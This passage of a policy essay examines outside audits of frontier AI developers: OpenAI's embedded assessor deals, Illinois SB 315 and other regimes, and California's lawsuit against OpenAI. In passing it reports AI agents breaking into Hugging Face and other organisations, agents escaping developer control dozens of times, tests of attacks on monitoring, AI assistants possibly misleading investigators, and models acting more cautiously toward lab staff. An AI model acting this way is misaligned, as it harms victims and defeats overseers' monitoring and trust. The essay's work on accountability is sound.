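OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

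- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company, whether models do this in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring.
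- **Transluce**, a non-profit AI lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A longer follow-up, planned for early 2027, would include how test results affect release decisions.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

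According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. OpenAI also says the work supports its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

Critics replied that this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual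 property reasons.

The limits on conversations could matter a great deal. In the example of the release rule, the auditor learned of the unreported score of 42% only because a tester mentioned it in an interview. Under Apollo's terms, that tester might not be on the list. Even if Apollo did speak to the tester, it could publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

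OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It is right about the lack of standards, but that doesn't explain why its assessors' access is so much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

### What kind of audits these were

The AI Assurance Levels grade audits of a whole developer, but most of these reviews covered much less. The table therefore gives the level that each review's access and methods most resemble, and choosing that level is partly a matter of judgement.

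| Review | Type | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Neither: advice on a test method | Below AAL-1 |
| Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports | Mainly output: a claim about the models' risk | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence |
| Attacks on monitoring systems | Process: one control | AAL-2 methods, very narrow scope |
| Hugging Face incident | Output: the agents' behaviour | AAL-2 evidence, one incident |
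| METR inside Anthropic | Potentially both | AAL-2, if the access works as described |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Both | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI | Output, with a process audit of monitoring planned | AAL-2 evidence, one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Process: how OpenAI tests alignment | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Neither: technical help | None |

No published review appears to have tested whether a developer complied with its whole safety framework. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest in breadth, but a reviewer can agree that a risk is low without checking whether staff ran every required test or the right person approved a release. thezvi complains that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR has the best chance of doing a full compliance audit, because it can publish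 findings about Anthropic's practices.

Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 audits to be ready by early to mid-2026. By the end of June, METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, attacked some of its monitoring and run the four-company pilot. Each of these used some AAL-2 methods, but nobody had combined them into an audit that covered several departments of one developer over months. The access such an audit needs came only in October, and only at Anthropic. The forecast was about what would be possible with investment, so the lack of a finished audit does not refute it, but it was probably a few months too optimistic.

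### Too few evaluators for fast-changing systems

METR took part in every completed review in the table, which leaves developers and the public very dependent on one organisation. Between late August and early November 2026, it published the Hugging Face investigation, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the test of OpenAI's monitoring and two reviews of risk-report sections, while six of its staff worked inside Anthropic. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint.

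Qualified auditors are hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. But he and the law professor Lilian Edwards warn that auditors who share an office with employees may become too friendly to criticise them.

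AI agents can do some of the reading. The Hugging Face transcripts were so long that the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of this model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their AI assistants had misled them on purpose. AI assistance made it possible to do the investigation in six days, but an auditor who relies on it needs time to check samples by hand and should preferably use a model from another developer.

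Reviews are also slow compared with how quickly the systems they examine change. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it during the test, and the public summary came out ten weeks after they finished. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's risk report appeared about twelve weeks after the report was published, and by then METR had evaluated a newer Claude model.

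Embedded assessors could shorten these delays because they don't have to negotiate access for every question. But an assessor working from an employee's account might see better behaviour from the models than a customer would. Transluce found in August that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI labs.

Developers could save evaluators much work by keeping records that outsiders can use. The Hugging Face transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct this. The investigators had to devise a way to estimate the timing, and they needed a third visit to get a nearly complete set of transcripts.

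## Who can act on the findings

OpenAI and Anthropic invited their outside reviewers and could have ignored most of their findings. Accountability requires someone an organisation can't ignore so easily. In a widely used definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, an organisation is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to a person or body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The supermarket can hold the bakery accountable in this sense because it can demand an explanation for underbaked loaves and buy its bread elsewhere. The auditor of the oven log only supplies evidence for others to act on.

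Four questions help to establish whether an audit regime makes a frontier developer accountable:

1. Who must undergo an audit, and what must the auditor examine?
2. Who sees the report?
3. What can happen after a bad finding?
4. Who checks the auditor?

### The audits that Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

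The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

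The audit covers one section of the Act, which contains the duties to follow the framework, publish reports on new models, send the state summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, and avoid misleading statements about safety. The duties to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check them directly. The gap is odd because a federal law can serve as a substitute under the Act only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well.

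The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't specify how unlikely such an incident must be before a developer may release a model.

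The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. An auditor can hardly judge this from an organisation chart, so the audit has to involve more than comparing documents.

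The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", but American accountants use that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, and frontier AI safety has no agreed equivalent.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or test systems, though an auditor could reasonably argue that it can't assess controls without doing so.

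Employees may also hesitate to talk to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to the auditor. An employee who told the auditor about an unreported test score might therefore have to rely on other laws for protection against dismissal. Adding the auditor to the Act's list of recipients would be a simple improvement.

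### From the Illinois report to a penalty

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

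The officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to obtain an unredacted report sometimes, perhaps in an investigation, because it exempted any held by the state from freedom of information requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

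After a bad report, a developer faces a penalty only if the attorney general sues and proves a violation, such as the developer's failure to follow its own framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and about half an hour of revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. Repeated violations could cost more, though a court would have to decide how to count them.

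The Act also doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, or to delay a release until it has fixed a fault. The audit may matter most as evidence. If a qualified auditor has signed a description of how the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can make a case much more easily, and the developer can't easily claim that it didn't know.

The penalty for breaking the framework also gives developers a reason to promise little and to word their promises too vaguely to test. A developer can loosen a promise it finds inconvenient, though it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Publication may embarrass the developer but does not prevent the change.

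No public body licenses the auditors or inspects their work. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, with the problems this usually brings. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the Act as part of a shift from relying on developers' own documents to having their claims independently verified, although nobody verifies the auditor's claims.

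Congress could override the requirement before the first audit takes place. A White House policy framework would preempt state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an AI policy database entry based on a copy from July, lists it as proposed, not enacted.

### California, New York and the European Union

The other main regimes give outside auditors less to do. The table applies the four questions to them:

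| Regime | What outsiders must examine | Who sees their findings | Possible consequences for the developer | Who checks the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework and related duties; internal controls | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | No required report | Up to $1 million per violation of the developer's own duties | No required auditor |
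| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | No required report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No required auditor |
| EU code of practice | Models that may pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No dedicated body |
| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls operate as intended | A committee of the developer's board | None specified | Nobody |

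California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and New York's RAISE Act share most of their definitions and thresholds with the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But neither requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire one. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

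*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work. At present, officials have to do the verifying themselves, largely from documents that the companies chose to write. These documents can show officials that a company's framework has no rule about internal use, but probably not that staff ignore a rule it does have.

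New York's law gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the job of overseeing AI developers. Such an office could build expertise and ask better questions than a prosecutor who looks at AI only after an accident. It would still benefit from an auditor who had spent three months inside the company.

The EU's code of practice uses outsiders mainly to test models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The developer sends its framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, which can ask for more. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the underlying AI Act. The EU therefore has stronger consequences than Illinois, but it has no annual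 outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

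- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

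This arrangement is familiar from finance. The fourth layer is useful because a board committee can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model before fixing a fault, which an outside auditor can't do. But "as intended" refers to the company's own intentions. Suppose a company intends its monitoring to check 10% of its agents' actions, and the auditor confirms that it does. The monitoring works as intended even if nearly all the dangerous actions are in the other 90%.

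*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The National Law Review notes that the accord includes no penalties and no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors, and does not require companies to publish the reports. The public may therefore have to rely on a company's own account of what its auditor found.

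The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue deceptive business practices, may offer an indirect route to enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC might act against companies that break public promises. A false claim to have an external auditor would be easy to prove, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

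The signatories acknowledge that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, and the Cato commentary mentions similar proposals in Congress. A law would need to add most of what the accord leaves out, because if it only copied the four layers and attached a fine, nobody could say with confidence when a company had broken them.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

Private auditors have already had to examine how large technology companies manage risk. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Among other things, the auditor examines how the company assesses and reduces the risks its service creates for elections, children and fundamental rights. As with frontier AI, the risks are hard to measure and the company makes the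 first assessment itself.

These audits fall under stricter rules than those in Illinois. The platform can redact the published report, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission with its reasons for each removal. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The Commission can also investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row.

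Most platforms hired one of the Big Four accounting firms, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Several large platforms therefore received a negative opinion even though their auditors found them compliant with most obligations. Readers could learn very little from the overall opinion and had to work through long tables of separate conclusions to find out what was wrong.

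Researchers and campaign groups made the more serious objection that auditors tended to check whether a platform had carried out and documented a risk assessment, but did little to challenge its judgement of the risks. Auditors also relied heavily on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. In some reports, they declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They may have had sensible legal reasons for this, but those were probably the duties readers most wanted to know about.

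The Commission's first fine under the Act did not depend on these audits. In December 2025 it fined X, the social media company, €120 million over its misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports appeared. One case can't establish how useful the audits are, and they may have helped the Commission or the platforms in ways outsiders can't see. But the Commission's own investigators were evidently important. Illinois plans to have auditors, but no regulator with powers and staff comparable to the Commission's.

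### Whether an audit protects the developer

A developer could use a favourable audit to deflect criticism or defend itself in court. Suppose its framework allows the release of a risky model with weak filters, the developer follows the framework, and the auditor finds substantial compliance. If someone then uses the model to cause a disaster, the developer can tell the victims that independent experts approved its processes, which most people would take to mean the experts thought the filters were adequate.

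As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would go further. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifiers would in effect decide whose victims could get compensation. If certifiers had to compete for developers' business, some would have a strong reason to be lenient.

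The Illinois law gives no such defence, and it leaves duties under other laws in place. A developer could still offer its audit report to a court as evidence that it took reasonable care. The Cato commentary considers this a benefit of audits because it could help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident or a blind spot in best practice. An audit can help with this if the auditor examined the precautions at issue, but not if the auditor only compared the company's conduct with its own promises, since those promises may themselves be reckless.

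If a favourable report brings a developer no advantage and an unfavourable one gives the attorney general evidence, the developer will want the least thorough auditor the law allows. American companies similarly seem to gain little from disclosing weaknesses in their financial controls early. A modest benefit for developers would be safer than a legal defence. For example, the law could reduce the penalty when an auditor finds a violation and the developer promptly fixes it and tells the state. The developer would then benefit from an auditor who found problems, and people it had harmed would keep their right to sue.

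### Redactions and oversight of auditors

Redaction can also prevent anyone from acting on a report. The rules that protect genuine secrets might also let a company remove the most embarrassing paragraph by calling it a cybersecurity matter. Under the Illinois law, the developer decides what to redact and does not need the auditor's agreement. The developer can also impose confidentiality requirements that might prevent the auditor from objecting in public.

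Illinois could reduce this problem by copying the European rule and giving officials the complete report. The auditor could also tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important to the conclusions, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the developer.

Auditors also need to be checked. California's AB 1405, as its sponsor proposed it, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. People could use the register to find out who does this work and whether anyone has complained about them. Registration wouldn't show that an auditor is competent, since a firm can register without knowing how to test a monitoring system.

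In 2022, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy, an oversight board for AI auditors. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, is an obvious model. A board for AI auditors could set minimum standards, read a sample of audit files and repeat some of the tests, as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

An oversight board would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and the auditors, and it could come under political pressure, as the PCAOB may have done. Funding should be less of a problem, because Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law and could extend those fees to pay for inspections. The emergency management agency has to report on the law every year from 2029 and may recommend changes, so it could propose inspections after seeing the first audits.

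The threat of lawsuits might also make auditors more careful. The Illinois law sets no penalty for poor auditing. Auditors might be liable under other laws, but members of the public often find it hard to sue an auditor they did not hire, as the women with PIP implants discovered. Making AI auditors fully liable for disasters would probably go too far. In Illinois, property damage counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion, which is more than ten times METR's recent funding. An auditor of that size would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, and most qualified organisations would refuse the work. It seems better to punish auditors who knowingly sign false reports, and to deal with careless ones through inspections and the loss of permission to audit.

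### California's suit against OpenAI

Public officials can also act without an audit law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

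The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's law against unfair competition. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers unlawful. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* adds that the state seeks monitoring systems, secure test environments and $2,500 for each violation.

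No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the state presents them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

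Other developers have had similar failures, including Anthropic, whose models broke into the systems of three organisations. That may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than the rest of the industry, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate or whether its statements about them were true.

The agreed scope of the independent investigation by METR and Redwood staff excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which is close to the centre of the state's case. OpenAI can fairly cite the report as evidence that it let outsiders examine what its agents did, but the report is not an outside opinion that the company's controls were sound.

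The suit may also show what information officials lack without regular audits. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's allegation that the company answered with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. If California had required an annual audit, the state could have asked for a specific report, written before the dispute by someone who had seen the company's records.

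The penalties may be small. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. It could owe far more if the court instead counted each person who relied on a misleading promise. An order to change the company's practices would probably matter more than the money.

If the state wins such an order, a judge would decide what OpenAI has to do, instead of leaving it to a framework that OpenAI can rewrite. The order might require the company to isolate its test environments from the internet, and an auditor could check this by trying to open an outside web page from inside one. If the page opened, that would be evidence that the company had disobeyed a court, which is usually much more serious than breaking its own policy. But courts are slow and can act only after a dispute has begun. In this case, the state sued four months after OpenAI's agents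 had broken into another company.
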